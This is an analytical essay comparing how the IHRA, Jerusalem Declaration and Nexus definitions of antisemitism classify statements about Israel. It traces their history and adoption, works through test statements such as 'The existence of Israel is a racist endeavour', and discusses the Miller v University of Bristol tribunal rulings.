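# How the IHRA, Jerusalem Declaration and Nexus definitions of antisemitism judge statements about Israel

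## The three definitions and how each reaches a verdict

Three short texts offer competing definitions of when speech about Israel is antisemitic. The most widely used is the working definition adopted in May 2016 by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body for Holocaust education, remembrance and research. In February 2021 a US task force released the Nexus Project's *The Nexus Document*, which it updated in June 2024. A group of scholars launched *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (JDA) in March 2021 as an alternative to the IHRA definition. All three classify myths about secret Jewish power as antisemitic, along with blaming Jews at large for what Israel does. They differ over harsh criticism of Israel, especially objections to its existence as a Jewish state.

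Zionism is support for a Jewish national state in the land of Israel, and anti-Zionism is opposition to one. The IHRA text does not use the word "Zionism"; its examples refer instead to the Jewish people's right to self-determination. Self-determination is a people's right to decide its political status, either through a state of its own or through autonomy within a shared one. Some supporters of the IHRA definition read it as condemning anti-Zionism outright. The JNS opinion article *IHRA definition remains the standard for fighting antisemitism* holds that under IHRA anyone who opposes the existence of the one Jewish state is antisemitic. The JDA calls anti-Zionism and antisemitism "categorically different", on the ground that nationalism of any kind is open to debate and bigotry is never acceptable, though it accepts that hostility to Zionism can be antisemitic.

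Four statements show where the texts agree and where they do not:

1. "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour."
2. "Suspend Israel from international sport for its conduct in Gaza", said by someone silent about other states.
3. "Boycott Israeli goods, universities and artists until Israel complies with international law."
4. "Replace Israel with one democratic state, with equal rights for all between the river and the sea."

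The first statement nearly repeats the wording of an IHRA example, and the JDA explicitly mentions both boycotts and a unitary democratic state. The second statement is harder to classify because the verdict depends largely on the speaker's unstated views of other countries.

### Where the texts came from

The IHRA definition began as a tool for collecting data on antisemitism. In 2004 the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, an EU agency, reported a rise in antisemitism and noted that its data collectors in different countries had no common definition. Kenneth Stern, then the antisemitism specialist at the American Jewish Committee (AJC), a US advocacy organization, recounts the new definition's origins in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Bad Deal*. He says the agency was using a provisional rule that treated antisemitism as a set of stereotypes about Jews. An attack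 on a Jew in Europe as a stand-in for Israelis counted as antisemitic if the attacker had transferred those stereotypes to Israelis, but not if the attacker was angry at something the Israeli government had done. By that reasoning, the firebombing of a Jewish school in Montreal that spring, in retaliation for Israel's assassination of a Hamas leader, was not antisemitic. Stern publicly raised the case with the agency's head in May 2004, and the AJC soon began work with the agency on a new definition.

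The agency issued the resulting *Working Definition of Antisemitism* in March 2005. It had six general examples, then a separate list of five about Israel, followed by a sentence protecting ordinary criticism of Israel. It never became official EU policy. The agency's successor took it off its website in 2013, explaining that it was clearing out unofficial documents, according to *The IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism* (2020), a briefing by the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a British charity that supports the definition.

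IHRA took up the text almost immediately. In *The IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism*, Weitzman (2019) recalls introducing it as chair of the responsible committee. IHRA had just spent five years agreeing on a definition of Holocaust denial, and he thought the matter too urgent for another debate of that length, so he proposed the 2005 wording with some edits. All 31 member countries had to consent, and the examples about Israel were the main obstacle. To win over reluctant governments, the negotiators moved the protective sentence ahead of the examples. They were still editing during the lunch break of the Bucharest meeting that adopted the text. The final version also merged the two lists into one list of eleven.

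Scholars of the Holocaust, Jewish studies and the Middle East wrote the JDA in response to those eleven examples, meeting in online workshops from June 2020 under the auspices of the Van Leer Jerusalem Institute. Amos Goldberg, one of the coordinators, said in DW's *A new definition for antisemitism?* that the problem was less IHRA's core definition than the examples attached to it. Seven of the eleven concern Israel: the five from the old separate list, plus two from the general list that mention Israel in passing (one on exaggerating the Holocaust, one on divided loyalty).

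In the Berman Archive's *Democracy and Antisemitism*, Nexus project director Jonathan Jacoby traces the Nexus Document to a task force that the University of Southern California began hosting in 2019 to separate arguments about Israel from arguments about antisemitism in US politics. A white paper came out in November 2020, and the document itself followed three months later. The task force has since moved its affiliation to the Bard Center for the Study of Hate, whose director, Kenneth Stern, helped draft the IHRA text.

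### How widely each is in use

Far more bodies have formally adopted the IHRA definition than either of the other two. The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Global Support for IHRA Antisemitism Definition Grew in 2025, Surpassing 1,300 Adoptions* (2026) counted 1,334 adopting bodies at the end of 2025, including 47 countries, 37 US states, 545 other regional and local authorities and 386 educational institutions. The organization campaigns for adoption, but it also reports that new adoptions fell from 97 in 2023 to 67 in 2025, which was still twice the 2024 figure. By its count, Malta is the only European Union member that has not adopted the definition (Combat Antisemitism Movement, 2026).

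In August 2026, the Dominican Republic announced that it would adopt the definition, as Wagenheim (2026) reported in *Dominican Republic to adopt IHRA definition of antisemitism*. Peru's new government also adopted it that year, according to JNS's *Peru adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*. The word "adoption" is used loosely. Cregor (2026), in *Italy formally adopts IHRA definition of antisemitism*, dates Italy's formal decision to November 2026, but Italy was already on the list in AJC's *Adoption of the Working Definition* (2025), which combines countries that adopted the text with countries that endorsed it. American states also acted in different ways, 18 by legislation and 19 by executive order or proclamation. Executive orders are easy to undo. Mayor Zohran Mamdani of New York revoked the city's order on the definition, which the Jewish Journal's *Why Is the International Holocaust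 Remembrance Alliance Definition of Antisemitism “Controversial”?* criticizes.

The JDA's supporters instead cite its signatories, who numbered 210 at its launch and now number more than 400, nearly all of them academics. The Biden administration wrote in its national strategy of May 2023 that it "welcomes and appreciates" the Nexus Document, but did not adopt it. Comparing totals is a little unfair to Nexus, because its leaders do not seek formal adoption. The Nexus Project opposes efforts to assert any single definition, and Jacoby said in September 2025 that no definition of antisemitism should be "adopted in any formal way", least of all in law. The remark appears in the Middle East Forum's *The Antisemitism Laundromat*, a hostile report that quotes him at length.

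### What each text contains

The core definition that IHRA (2016) adopted is brief and rather vague. It describes antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews" that can take the form of hatred, with manifestations that target Jewish or non-Jewish people, their property, and Jewish institutions. The next paragraph, the first to mention Israel, says that manifestations might include targeting Israel "conceived as a Jewish collectivity", but that criticism "similar to that leveled against any other country" cannot count as antisemitic. The text then lists eleven examples that "could, taking into account the overall context" be antisemitic, and says that such examples are "not limited to" the ones listed.

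Supporters rely heavily on the protective sentence. Weitzman paraphrases it as covering "legitimate" criticism, and the Jewish Journal article takes it to cover actual criticism of Israel in general. The sentence is narrower than either paraphrase. It protects criticism only if it is similar to what people say about other countries, so a reader has to check that first. Criticism with no obvious parallel is not protected, but that alone does not make it antisemitic.

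Some critics argue that IHRA formally adopted only the short boxed passage, not the examples. Weitzman and the Romanian diplomat who chaired IHRA in 2016 rejected this in a joint statement, saying that the plenary adopted the whole document, examples included, "as one piece".

The JDA opens with a preamble and then a single sentence. That sentence defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews", and treats Jewish institutions targeted for being Jewish in the same way. Fifteen guidelines follow in three groups:

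- Guidelines 1 to 5 are general. They cover sweeping generalizations, conspiracy myths, coded speech and Holocaust denial.
- Guidelines 6 to 10 give examples about Israel and Palestine that are antisemitic "on the face of it", such as requiring Jews, because they are Jews, to condemn Israel in public.
- Guidelines 11 to 15 list views and actions that are not antisemitic on the face of it, even if a reader dislikes them. Evidence-based criticism of Israel's founding principles is one of them.

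The Nexus Document defines antisemitism as "anti-Jewish beliefs, attitudes, actions or systemic conditions" and is the only one of the three definitions to include conditions that no individual need intend. Its list of what is antisemitic has nine items. Seven describe offenses, covering conspiracy tropes, collective guilt, violence, incitement, denial of self-determination and unequal treatment of Israel "solely because it is a Jewish state". Items 1 and 2 are guidance to take Jews' claims of antisemitism seriously and to hold speech about Israel to the same standards as antisemitic behavior in general. A second list, of what is not antisemitic, has five items, one of which is instead a warning against using accusations of antisemitism to suppress criticism.

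### Flags, clears, leaves open

Each definition can give a statement about Israel one of three verdicts. It flags statements it lists as antisemitic, clears those it lists as not antisemitic in themselves, and leaves the rest open.

The three definitions differ on the accusation that Israel practices apartheid. Under guideline 13 of the JDA, comparing Israel with other historical cases, including apartheid, is not antisemitic in and of itself, "even if contentious." Nexus has no entry for apartheid, but its second list covers "contentious, strident, or harsh criticism" of Israeli policy, and the accusation fits that description. The IHRA text does not mention apartheid either, but its list of examples is open-ended, so the omission does not mean that the accusation is permitted. Its protection for criticism "similar" to that of other countries does not settle the matter, because people disagree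 about whether critics level similar charges at comparable states. The IHRA definition therefore leaves the question open, and its users decide according to their own convictions. The Antisemitism Policy Trust, for example, accepts that people may call specific Israeli policies racist under the IHRA definition.

The JDA and Nexus are more definite about how to judge statements they do not list. If a statement is on neither of the JDA's two Israel lists, readers apply its one-sentence definition and five general guidelines. If a statement is on neither Nexus list, they apply the ordinary standards for anti-Jewish behavior. In both cases, the question is whether the speaker has wronged Jews as Jews.

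With two lists, one statement can fit both, a problem IHRA largely avoids. The JDA asks readers to take guidelines 6 to 15 together, and its published answers to questions resolve the most likely conflict. Guideline 10 protects the right of Jews in Israel to exist and flourish as Jews, and the answers explain that this right belongs to Israel's Jewish inhabitants "whatever its constitution or name", so opposing the present constitution does not by itself violate it. Nexus has a similar overlap between unequal treatment of Israel, which is on its first list, and disproportionate attention to Israel, which is on its second, and it distinguishes them by the speaker's reason.

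None of the verdicts is final. IHRA says only that its examples "could" be antisemitic, so a speaker whose words match one may still be cleared once someone has looked at the context. The JDA clears some statements and actions only "on the face of it", and says that a boycott, for instance, can turn out to be antisemitic under its general guidelines. In practice, a speaker whose words match an IHRA example needs context to show that they aren't antisemitic, while an accuser needs context to show that words the JDA or Nexus would clear are antisemitic.

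Both camps have criticized the lists of permitted speech. The JNS article objects that Nexus allows conduct that IHRA would not, particularly about Zionism. Palestine Legal, a group that assists people targeted over activism for Palestinian rights, cautiously welcomed the JDA but told Middle East Eye that it still reinforces the "policing" of how Palestinians may speak about their own oppression.

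### What counts as context

Each of the three definitions has a context clause, which is wording that makes the verdict depend on circumstances. These clauses differ considerably in how much they help a reader reach a verdict.

| Kind of evidence | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or motive | Not named; part of "the overall context" | Named in the preamble | Written into single items, e.g. "because they are Jews" |
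| Pattern of speech over time | Not named | Named in the preamble | Not named |
| Who the speaker is | Not named | Named in the preamble | Mentioned once, as "personal or national experience" |

IHRA's conditional clause about context was a late compromise. Three people who worked on the 2005 text, Andrew Baker, Deidre Berger and Michael Whine, write in ECAJ's *Open letter on the origins of the IHRA working definition* (2021) that they knew some would say the Israel examples could be used to label critics as antisemitic. They added the clause "to strike the necessary balance", but did not specify what a reader should look for. In 2016 a committee of the British House of Commons tried to do so, proposing that criticism of Israel should count as antisemitic only with evidence of antisemitic intent. The British government rejected the proposal. The Antisemitism Policy Trust defends that decision,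 arguing that accused people could escape the charge simply by denying the intent. That is a fair worry, although evidence other than the speaker's own word can show intent.

The JDA's clause is the most detailed. Its preamble gives the example of hostility to Israel, which could be an expression of antisemitic animus, a reaction to a human rights violation, or the emotion a Palestinian feels because of their experience at the hands of the state. The same sentence may therefore be judged differently depending on who says it, and someone who has only an anonymous post to judge will lack most of the evidence the preamble mentions.

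Nexus has no general context clause. It puts conditions inside the individual items, so the evidence required varies. Treating Israel by different standards is antisemitic only if the reason is that it is a Jewish state, which requires evidence of motive. Hostility that provokes violence against Jews is antisemitic if the speaker acted "intentionally or irresponsibly", so recklessness is enough. The standard is lower still for tropes, because it is antisemitic to promote myths about Israel that "derive from and/or reinforce" antisemitic ones, and a person can reinforce a myth without meaning to. The second list also gives innocent explanations: opposition to nationalism in general, a family's experience of Israel's creation, or an American's interest in where $4 billion of US aid goes.

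### The Nexus wording before and after June 2024

Older copies of the Nexus Document still circulate, and they differ from the current one. *Antisemitism, Anti-Zionism, and Anti-Zionist Jews* (Klein Halevi, 2024), a set of readings for a July 2024 session, reprints the earlier version. That version's item on political solutions ends at the same point as the wording that The Forward's *New antisemitism definition does not include most criticism of Israel or Zionism* quoted at the 2021 launch.

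In the older introduction, Israel "can be a target" of antisemitism; in the current one, it "is a magnet for and a target of" antisemitic behavior. The second list has grown from four items to five, with the addition of a warning against using accusations of antisemitism to suppress criticism.

The third change affects item 8, on political solutions. The older item made it antisemitic to advocate a solution that denies Jews the right to define themselves as a people, and thereby denies them, because they are Jews, the right to self-determination. The current item adds denial of "the right to physical safety and full human, civil, and religious rights". The addition gives more weight to what would happen to Jews under a proposed arrangement, which bears on the fourth test statement. But the opening condition remains, so read literally, item 8 would still not cover a plan that endangered Jews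 while recognizing them as a people. Together, the revisions make the language about antisemitism aimed at Israel firmer and add a caution about false accusations of it.

### What the authors say the texts are for

IHRA labels its definition "non-legally binding", and Weitzman cites the label as proof that the drafters did not intend to restrict free speech. But in 2016 the IHRA chair hoped, in a statement still available on the Embassy of Israel's *IHRA Working Definition of Antisemitism*, that other international bodies would "take action on a legally binding working definition". The European Commission's *Definition of antisemitism* is closer to the non-binding view. It recommends the definition above all for education and training, and asks for due diligence in identifying incidents to protect freedom of expression. IHRA now lists among the benefits of its definition that researchers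 and civil society groups use it to moderate online content, "including by training AI tools".

The JDA is more restrictive. It answers "No, it should not" when asked whether it should be used as part of a hate speech code, and adds that it is not a legal or quasi-legal instrument of any kind. It does say that it can help in applying anti-discrimination law within the limits set by free expression, and it invites institutions that have already adopted IHRA to use it as a corrective. Its critics doubt that it would be much use outside universities. The Algemeiner's *Why the Flawed ‘Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism’ Risks Setting Back Efforts* (2021) points out that it is more than twice as long as the IHRA text, and finds it hard to imagine a football stadium's safety officer working through it to assess a complaint. The same article faults the scholars who drafted the JDA for not consulting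 Jewish community organizations or hate crime monitors. The JDA's preamble mentions consultation with "members of civil society" but doesn't name any.

The Nexus Project describes its text as a guide for policymakers and community leaders.

The best-known objection to how institutions use the IHRA definition comes from Stern. He has told legislatures in several hearings that he was the lead drafter of the original text, and that its examples were meant to help data collectors take what he calls a societal temperature. Certain expressions about Israel are worth recording because they become more common when antisemitism rises, but a person who uses them is not necessarily hostile to Jews. A count can still show a trend despite some misclassified cases, whereas a misclassification in a disciplinary hearing harms a particular student or teacher. Stern says that since 2010 advocacy groups have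 turned the definition into a "de facto hate speech code", citing it in complaints about assigned readings, films and visiting speakers.

Stern is a Zionist, and part of his objection concerns Jews who are not. In *Written Testimony of Kenneth S. Stern*, Stern (2025) told a US Senate committee that a growing number of young Jews reach anti-Zionism through their Judaism. He disagrees with them, but does not want a government to settle the argument by calling them antisemites. Stern (2025) also asked Canadian senators to imagine a university that adopted the IHRA definition and, for fairness, one of the existing definitions of anti-Palestinian racism. He asked what an administrator should do if one student said that Palestine will be free from the river to the sea, and another said that Israel has a right to a Jewish state between the river and the sea.

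Baker, Berger and Whine dispute Stern's role and his conclusion. In their open letter they call it "simply not true" that he was the primary drafter, and describe him as a communications hub for other people's proposals. Yet just over three years earlier, Baker (2017) had told Congress that it fell to Stern "to draft and circulate the various versions" until the group reached consensus. On the definition's purpose, the three write that the text was "not a speech code etched in stone", which is close to Stern's position. But they also write that its use was "neither defined nor circumscribed", and that they meant it for police, prosecutors and judges as well as for people who record incidents. The Antisemitism Policy Trust adds that Stern recommended the definition to governments in 2010, with campus speech as his only reservation.

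The opening sentence of the 2005 *Working Definition of Antisemitism* partly supports both sides. It describes the document as a practical guide for "identifying incidents, collecting data", as Stern maintains, but also for supporting the enforcement of legislation, which goes beyond counting. It does not mention universities or codes of conduct. When IHRA adopted the text, it replaced this sentence with one saying only that the examples would guide IHRA in its own work.

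The two camps have since moved further apart. The Combat Antisemitism Movement now urges governments to codify the IHRA definition and universities to write it into student conduct codes and disciplinary procedures. The National Secular Lobby's *What is the IHRA antisemitism definition, and why is it contested?* (2026) reports that the Australian government's antisemitism envoy called in October 2026 for embedding it across government, schools and universities, and that the Jewish Council of Australia attacked the plan as a threat to free speech. The same month, a review for the British government recommended encouraging English schools and colleges to adopt the definition, and ministers accepted the recommendation. Stern responded in an interview with Zeteo that the definition is now "so poisoned I wouldn't use it".

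## The statement that Israel's existence is a racist endeavour

Of the four test statements, this one comes closest to the wording of any of the three definitions. One of the IHRA definition's eleven examples is "Denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination", and its only illustration is "claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor". Statement 1, "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour", omits only the words "a State of". On a plain reading, the IHRA definition flags it, subject to the usual proviso about overall context.

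### "A State of Israel"

A narrower reading of IHRA's illustration depends on the indefinite article. On this reading, the illustration covers the claim that *a* State of Israel is a racist endeavor, because that claim condemns every possible Israel, whatever its borders, laws or government. It leaves Jews no acceptable way to have a state there, which amounts to denying them self-determination. The illustration doesn't cover the claim that *the* State of Israel is a racist endeavor, because someone who says this may be condemning only the country as it is now and might accept an Israel with different laws. The rest of the definition gives this reading a little support, because it twice uses "the state of Israel" for the existing country.

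Statement 1 has no article, so under the narrow reading the verdict depends on whether the speaker thinks Israel could change its laws, stop being racist and still be Israel. If so, the speaker is criticizing the present state, although "existence" is an odd word for that. Otherwise, the speaker is making the claim in IHRA's illustration.

The French version of the definition is a problem for this reading. Its example is the claim that the existence of "l'État d'Israël", with the definite article, is "le fruit d'une entreprise raciste", the fruit of a racist undertaking. An official who works in French therefore cannot use the argument about "a State", and has to consider claims about Israel's founding more carefully. Hertig Randall and Imbeck (2020), two legal scholars at the University of Geneva, note the difference in *The IHRA working definition of antisemitism: a legal analysis*, written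 for the Swiss government's anti-racism service. They think the English version concentrates more on the present than the French does, and so could extend to criticism of current policies.

Another difficulty is that the "racist endeavor" claim follows "e.g.", so a statement that doesn't match this illustration can still fall under the main clause about denying self-determination. A person who says that this particular state is racist, should disappear, and should have no Jewish successor of any kind has denied the right without condemning all possible Israels. The article "a" can therefore help a speaker who accepts some form of Jewish self-determination, but it does little for anyone else.

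Hertig Randall and Imbeck conclude that even a very strong claim, such as calling Israel a "racist endeavour", is not antisemitic when considered apart from its context. The word "could" in the sentence that introduces IHRA's list of examples supports their conclusion. However, many users of the definition treat a match with the example as enough to call a statement antisemitic.

### The Jerusalem Declaration's two routes

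*The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* treats statement 1 as not antisemitic, on the face of it, under either of two guidelines. Guideline 12 covers "criticizing or opposing Zionism as a form of nationalism" and sets no standard for the quality of the argument. Guideline 13 covers criticism of Israel's "institutions and founding principles" and adds that pointing out systematic racial discrimination is not antisemitic, but it protects only "evidence-based" criticism. A slogan on a placard contains no evidence, so its holder must rely on guideline 12, or on guideline 15, under which political speech need not be measured or reasonable.

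The Jerusalem Declaration does not treat the statement itself as antisemitic, but under its Guideline 4, portraying Israel as "the ultimate evil" can be a coded way of stigmatizing Jews. A speaker who went on to call Israel the source of the world's racism would have moved from criticizing a state toward the older idea that links Jews with the forces of evil. Guideline 10, on the rights of Jews who live in Israel, does not rule out objections to the state's founding idea.

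In a review article on the competing definitions, Bogle finds it bold that the JDA's Guideline 13 includes founding principles among the things people may criticize. He cites Michal Cotler-Wunsh, a former member of Israel's parliament, who he says would connect those principles with the Holocaust and the persecution of Jews in Europe. If the founding idea was refuge from racism, calling it racist reverses the history. The JDA's preamble partly answers this objection by stating that a finding of "not antisemitic" does not endorse the view in question, so someone can think statement 1 false or cruel and still accept the JDA's verdict on it.

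### "Jews alone" in the Nexus Document

Item 7 of the Nexus Project's text resembles the IHRA example but adds two conditions. It flags hostile treatment of Israel when the reasoning denies "Jews alone" the right to call themselves a people and have "any form of self-determination". Statement 1 does not mention other peoples or address whether Jews may have a form of self-determination other than the present state, so as worded it meets neither condition.

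The second Nexus list, meanwhile, favors the speaker. It protects harsh criticism of the actions "that led to the creation of Israel", and anyone who makes statement 1 can appeal to the innocent reasons it gives for opposing Zionism.

Three people could say "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" for different reasons. One believes that any state which puts a single ethnic group first is racist. Another is a Palestinian whose grandparents lost their home in 1948. The third believes that every nation deserves its own state except the Jews, who should not have one anywhere. Nexus flags only the third person's statement. The IHRA example has no equivalent of the word "alone" in Nexus, so it treats all three statements as suspect and leaves context to separate them.

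The word "alone" in item 7 gives a clear principle, but readers often lack the facts needed to apply it. Speakers rarely say "Jews alone", so the reader usually has to infer it. For example, a campaigner may call Israel's existence racist and also support a Palestinian national state. A critic will say that he grants one people what he refuses another. He may reply that he objects to building a state for one people where another already lived, and that he would object whoever did it. To test that reply, a reader would have to know what he thinks about comparable cases, and Nexus does not say how much inconsistency is enough.

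### Three variants

Small changes in wording alter the verdicts.

| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration | Nexus Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The existence of Israel is a racist endeavour" | Flags, subject to context | Clears | Clears, unless the reason is that Jews alone lack the right |
| "Jews are a religion, not a people, so they have no right to a state" | Flags, subject to context | Leaves open | Leaves open; flags if the speaker singles out Jews |
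| "No people has a right to an ethnic state, Jews included" | Leaves open, with a good argument for clearing | Clears | Clears |
| "Israel was founded on the dispossession of Palestinians" | Clears, if the reader accepts parallels with other countries | Clears | Clears |

The statement "Jews are a religion, not a people, so they have no right to a state" doesn't mention racism, but it denies self-determination more directly than statement 1 does, because only peoples have that right and the speaker says Jews are not one. It therefore clearly falls under IHRA's main clause. The JDA protects the conclusion, since opposing a Jewish state is opposing Zionism, but it has no entry for the claim that Jews are not a people. To judge that claim, a reader has to use the JDA's core definition and decide whether the speaker is hostile to Jews as Jews.

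The same premise is relevant to item 7 of Nexus, which concerns the right of Jews to "define themselves" as a people. A speaker could avoid falling under this item by showing that he applies the same rule to everyone and thinks Catholics and Muslims have no claim to a state either. But most people let other groups define themselves, so refusing to let Jews do so can suggest that the speaker is singling them out. Item 8 omits the word "alone" when it refers to denying peoplehood, but it applies only to someone advocating a political solution.

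Some Jews have denied that Jews are a nation, and so have open antisemites. American Reform rabbis declared in their Pittsburgh Platform of 1885 that Jews were no longer a nation but a religious community. Hertig Randall and Imbeck describe *Pavel Ivanov v. Russia*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. Ivanov had told his trial court that a "Zion-Fascist leadership of the Jewry" was the source of Russia's evils, and asked whether Jews were a nation at all. On appeal he again denied that a Jewish nation existed. Hertig Randall and Imbeck call his submissions clearly antisemitic in their context. That is a fair reading, but it depends as much on what he said about Jewish power as on his views about nationhood.

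The variant "No people has a right to an ethnic state, Jews included" closely fits Nexus's own example of an innocent motive, opposition to "ethnonationalist ideology". The JDA treats it as not antisemitic under guideline 12. IHRA is less clear. The speaker denies Jews an ethnic state, and IHRA's example makes no exception for people who deny one to everybody. But under IHRA's protective sentence, criticism similar to what other countries receive "cannot" be antisemitic, which is stronger than the "could" that introduces the examples. A universal objection to ethnic states applies to many countries, so the speaker has a good defense if the principle is sincere.

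"Israel was founded on the dispossession of Palestinians" is a historical claim about who lost land and homes. It neither calls the state racist nor says that it should not exist. The JDA allows it as criticism of founding principles if it is based on evidence, and Nexus expressly allows criticism of the actions that created Israel. IHRA's protective sentence should also cover it, because people commonly describe the founding of the United States and Australia in the same way. The French wording, which refers to the "fruit" of a racist undertaking, is closer to this statement than the English is, but a reader would still have to add the accusation of racism. If the speaker adds "and so it has no right to exist", the statement also draws a conclusion about Jewish self-determination, and IHRA users would then flag it.

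### Whether the statement denies Jews an equal right

The argument for flagging statement 1 begins with equality. Jews are a people, and other peoples have national states. Critics who condemn what those states do seldom call their existence racist. Calling Israel's existence racist therefore denies Jews something that others enjoy without having to defend it. Natan Sharansky, a former Soviet dissident who became an Israeli politician, proposed a test for distinguishing criticism of Israel from antisemitism, with three parts: demonization, double standards and delegitimization. Hertig Randall and Imbeck see IHRA's self-determination example as taking up the idea of delegitimization.

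Opponents deny that Israel is the only target. David Miller, a British sociologist who holds that Zionism is inherently racist, for example, also objects to other nationalisms. The Employment Tribunal's *Reserved Judgment* (2024) on his dismissal from the University of Bristol records that he groups Palestine with Ireland, Algeria and South Africa as settler-colonial conflicts. He describes himself as opposed to Loyalism in Ireland but not to Protestants, and to Afrikaner nationalism in South Africa but not to white people.

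Supporters of flagging reject the comparison. They argue that French settlers in Algeria had France to go back to, while the Jews who came to Palestine had an ancient connection to the land and many had nowhere else to go. In their view, treating these Jews as colonists assumes that they do not belong there, which is the point in dispute. Opponents answer that an ancient connection does not settle what a movement may do to the people already living there. The two sides disagree about history and about what gives a people a claim to territory. A person can hold either position with or without contempt for the other people.

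An Israeli basic law of 2018 says that exercising national self-determination in the State of Israel is "unique to the Jewish People". Critics cite the law as evidence for statement 1, because about a fifth of Israel's citizens are Arab and the law reserves a collective right for the majority. Defenders reply that many nation states define themselves by one nation's language, culture and history, and that individual equality does not depend on who holds the national right. Hertig Randall and Imbeck consider it a legitimate use of free expression to criticise the law for failing to protect minorities, or to criticise the idea of a "Jewish state".

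### Whether self-determination means a state

IHRA lists the claim that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavour as an example of denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination. The claim denies that right only if self-determination includes a right to a state, or at least a right to keep an existing one.

International law does not equate self-determination with statehood. Under the UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, a people can exercise self-determination by forming an independent state, freely associating with an existing one, integrating into one, or taking on any other political status it freely chooses. A person can therefore say that a Jewish state is a racist project and still support Jewish self-determination, in the form of communal autonomy or a constitutional partnership with Palestinians. The phrase "any form" in item 7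 of Nexus allows for this position, which IHRA's example does not mention.

Supporters of the IHRA example can cite the same UN declaration, which leaves the choice of status to the people concerned. Jews in Israel have already chosen a state, and telling them that they may have autonomy instead overrides their choice. They also point out that Israel already exists, and that taking away a state that millions of people live in is different from refusing a national movement its first state. Jews lived as minorities under other peoples' governments for centuries, and their protection depended on those governments' goodwill.

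This is a serious reply, but it leaves out the Palestinians, who are also a people with the same right to choose their status. Many of them live in the same territory, so one people's choice cannot settle the matter for both. Hertig Randall and Imbeck think people could misuse the example to stifle academic and political debate, partly because lawyers disagree about what the right to self-determination contains and who holds it. The argument about minority protection concerns the consequences of abolishing Israel. It is a strong reason to oppose abolition, but a person can weigh it and remain unconvinced without disliking Jews.

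In a 2017 passage that Hertig Randall and Imbeck quote, Stern asked why denying Palestinian self-determination is not bigotry against Palestinians if denying Jewish self-determination is antisemitic. A university that treated both denials as bigotry might have to police pro-Israel groups that oppose a two-state solution or call the Palestinian people a myth. A supporter of the IHRA example could consistently condemn both denials, but institutions would then treat many more political opinions as bigotry.

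### How Jews and Palestinians hear the statement

Supporters of flagging the statement also point to its effect on Jewish listeners. Nearly half of the world's Jews live in Israel, and many others have family there or regard its existence as insurance against persecution. They may reasonably take the statement as a judgment on themselves and on people they love. The Nexus Document's first two items together treat a Jewish listener's perception as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of antisemitism. Jewish listeners also disagree with one another, as Stern's testimony about young Jewish anti-Zionists indicates.

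For many Palestinians, statement 1 summarises their family history. Hundreds of thousands of Palestinians fled or were driven out during the war in which Israel was established, and Israel did not let most of them return. If a definition of antisemitism treats "racist" as a suspect description of those events, Palestinians have to defend themselves against a charge of bigotry before anyone listens to their account.

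Those who would flag the statement reply that Palestinians can say all of this without it. They can describe expulsions, name the laws they consider racist and demand redress, all of which the IHRA definition allows. It applies to the further claim that the whole state is a racist undertaking. Opponents doubt that anyone can tell the two apart in practice. Hertig Randall and Imbeck warn that when institutions attach penalties to vague wording, people censor legitimate criticism because they cannot predict what will get them into trouble. A student who thinks "founded on dispossession" is safe and "racist endeavour" is not may decide to avoid both phrases.

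### Miller v University of Bristol

Judges have had to separate opposition to Zionism from hostility to Jews under laws that use none of the three definitions. The fullest British example is Miller's case against his employer, the University of Bristol. In February 2021 he told an online meeting that the aim was "to end Zionism as a functioning ideology of the world", told the *Jewish Chronicle* that a "violent, racist foreign regime" was using Jewish students as political pawns, and wrote to a student journalist that Zionism "is and always has been a racist, violent, imperialist ideology". The university dismissed him that October.

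Before the dismissal, Bristol, which had adopted the IHRA definition in late 2019, asked an independent barrister to consider it when she reviewed the February comments. According to the Employment Tribunal's *Judgment Summary* (2024), she concluded that the comments were not antisemitic, though some of them would have offended many people. The comments were close to statement 1, but the case has limited value as a precedent because Miller spoke of Zionism and of a regime, and did not use the exact wording about Israel's existence.

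Miller then claimed that Bristol had discriminated against him because of his philosophical belief that Zionism is inherently racist, imperialist and colonial, and that people should oppose it. He defined Zionism as the view that a Jewish state ought to exist in the former British Mandate of Palestine. British law protects a belief if it is genuinely held, is more than an opinion based on currently available information, concerns a weighty aspect of human life, is reasonably cogent and serious, and is "worthy of respect in a democratic society". In February 2024 the tribunal decided that Miller's belief passed all five tests, and that his dismissal was discriminatory, unfair and wrongful.

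The university appealed and, on August 4, 2026, lost on every question of liability. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's judgment, *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026), bears directly on statement 1. The judges held that it is coherent to call an ideology racist if it promotes a state for one race of people in a territory where many people of another race live. They added that whether Miller's beliefs are right or wrong "is not the issue". The original tribunal had taken the same approach. *Anti-Zionism as a protected belief* (Cranmer, 2024) quotes that tribunal's statement that a court does not inquire into a belief's validity.

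The "worthy of respect" test is also much easier to pass than the phrase suggests. The appeal judges relied on earlier case law under which a belief fails only if it is comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism, or espouses grave violence and hatred. Offensive beliefs can pass, and so can some that amount to milder hate speech. A belief could therefore in principle be antisemitic under one of the three definitions and still qualify for protection.

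The tribunal made two findings of fact that helped Miller. It accepted that he did not support violence against Zionism, and that he did not oppose Jewish self-determination as such, or even a mainly Jewish state somewhere in the world. He opposed the "exclusive realisation" of Jewish self-determination in a land with a large non-Jewish population. Nexus makes much the same distinction, and a speaker with that view would not satisfy item 7. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the view was antisemitic, because Bristol's lawyers had confirmed in September 2023 that they were not alleging it. Dickinson notes in *The Miller judgment draws its line through students* that the IHRA definition played no part in the issues on appeal.

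Both tribunals treated Miller's remarks about Bristol's Jewish Society and its members as separate from his protected belief about Zionism, and as misconduct that deserved a lesser penalty than dismissal. The first tribunal therefore halved his compensation for unfair dismissal, and the reduction stood on appeal. In August 2023, after his dismissal, Miller also wrote that Jews "are not discriminated against" and are overrepresented in positions of power. The first tribunal called these posts "of a different order" and noted that he did not connect them coherently to his protected belief. It put the chance that they would have led to a fair dismissal at 30%, but the appeal judges found that it had not adequately explained the figure.

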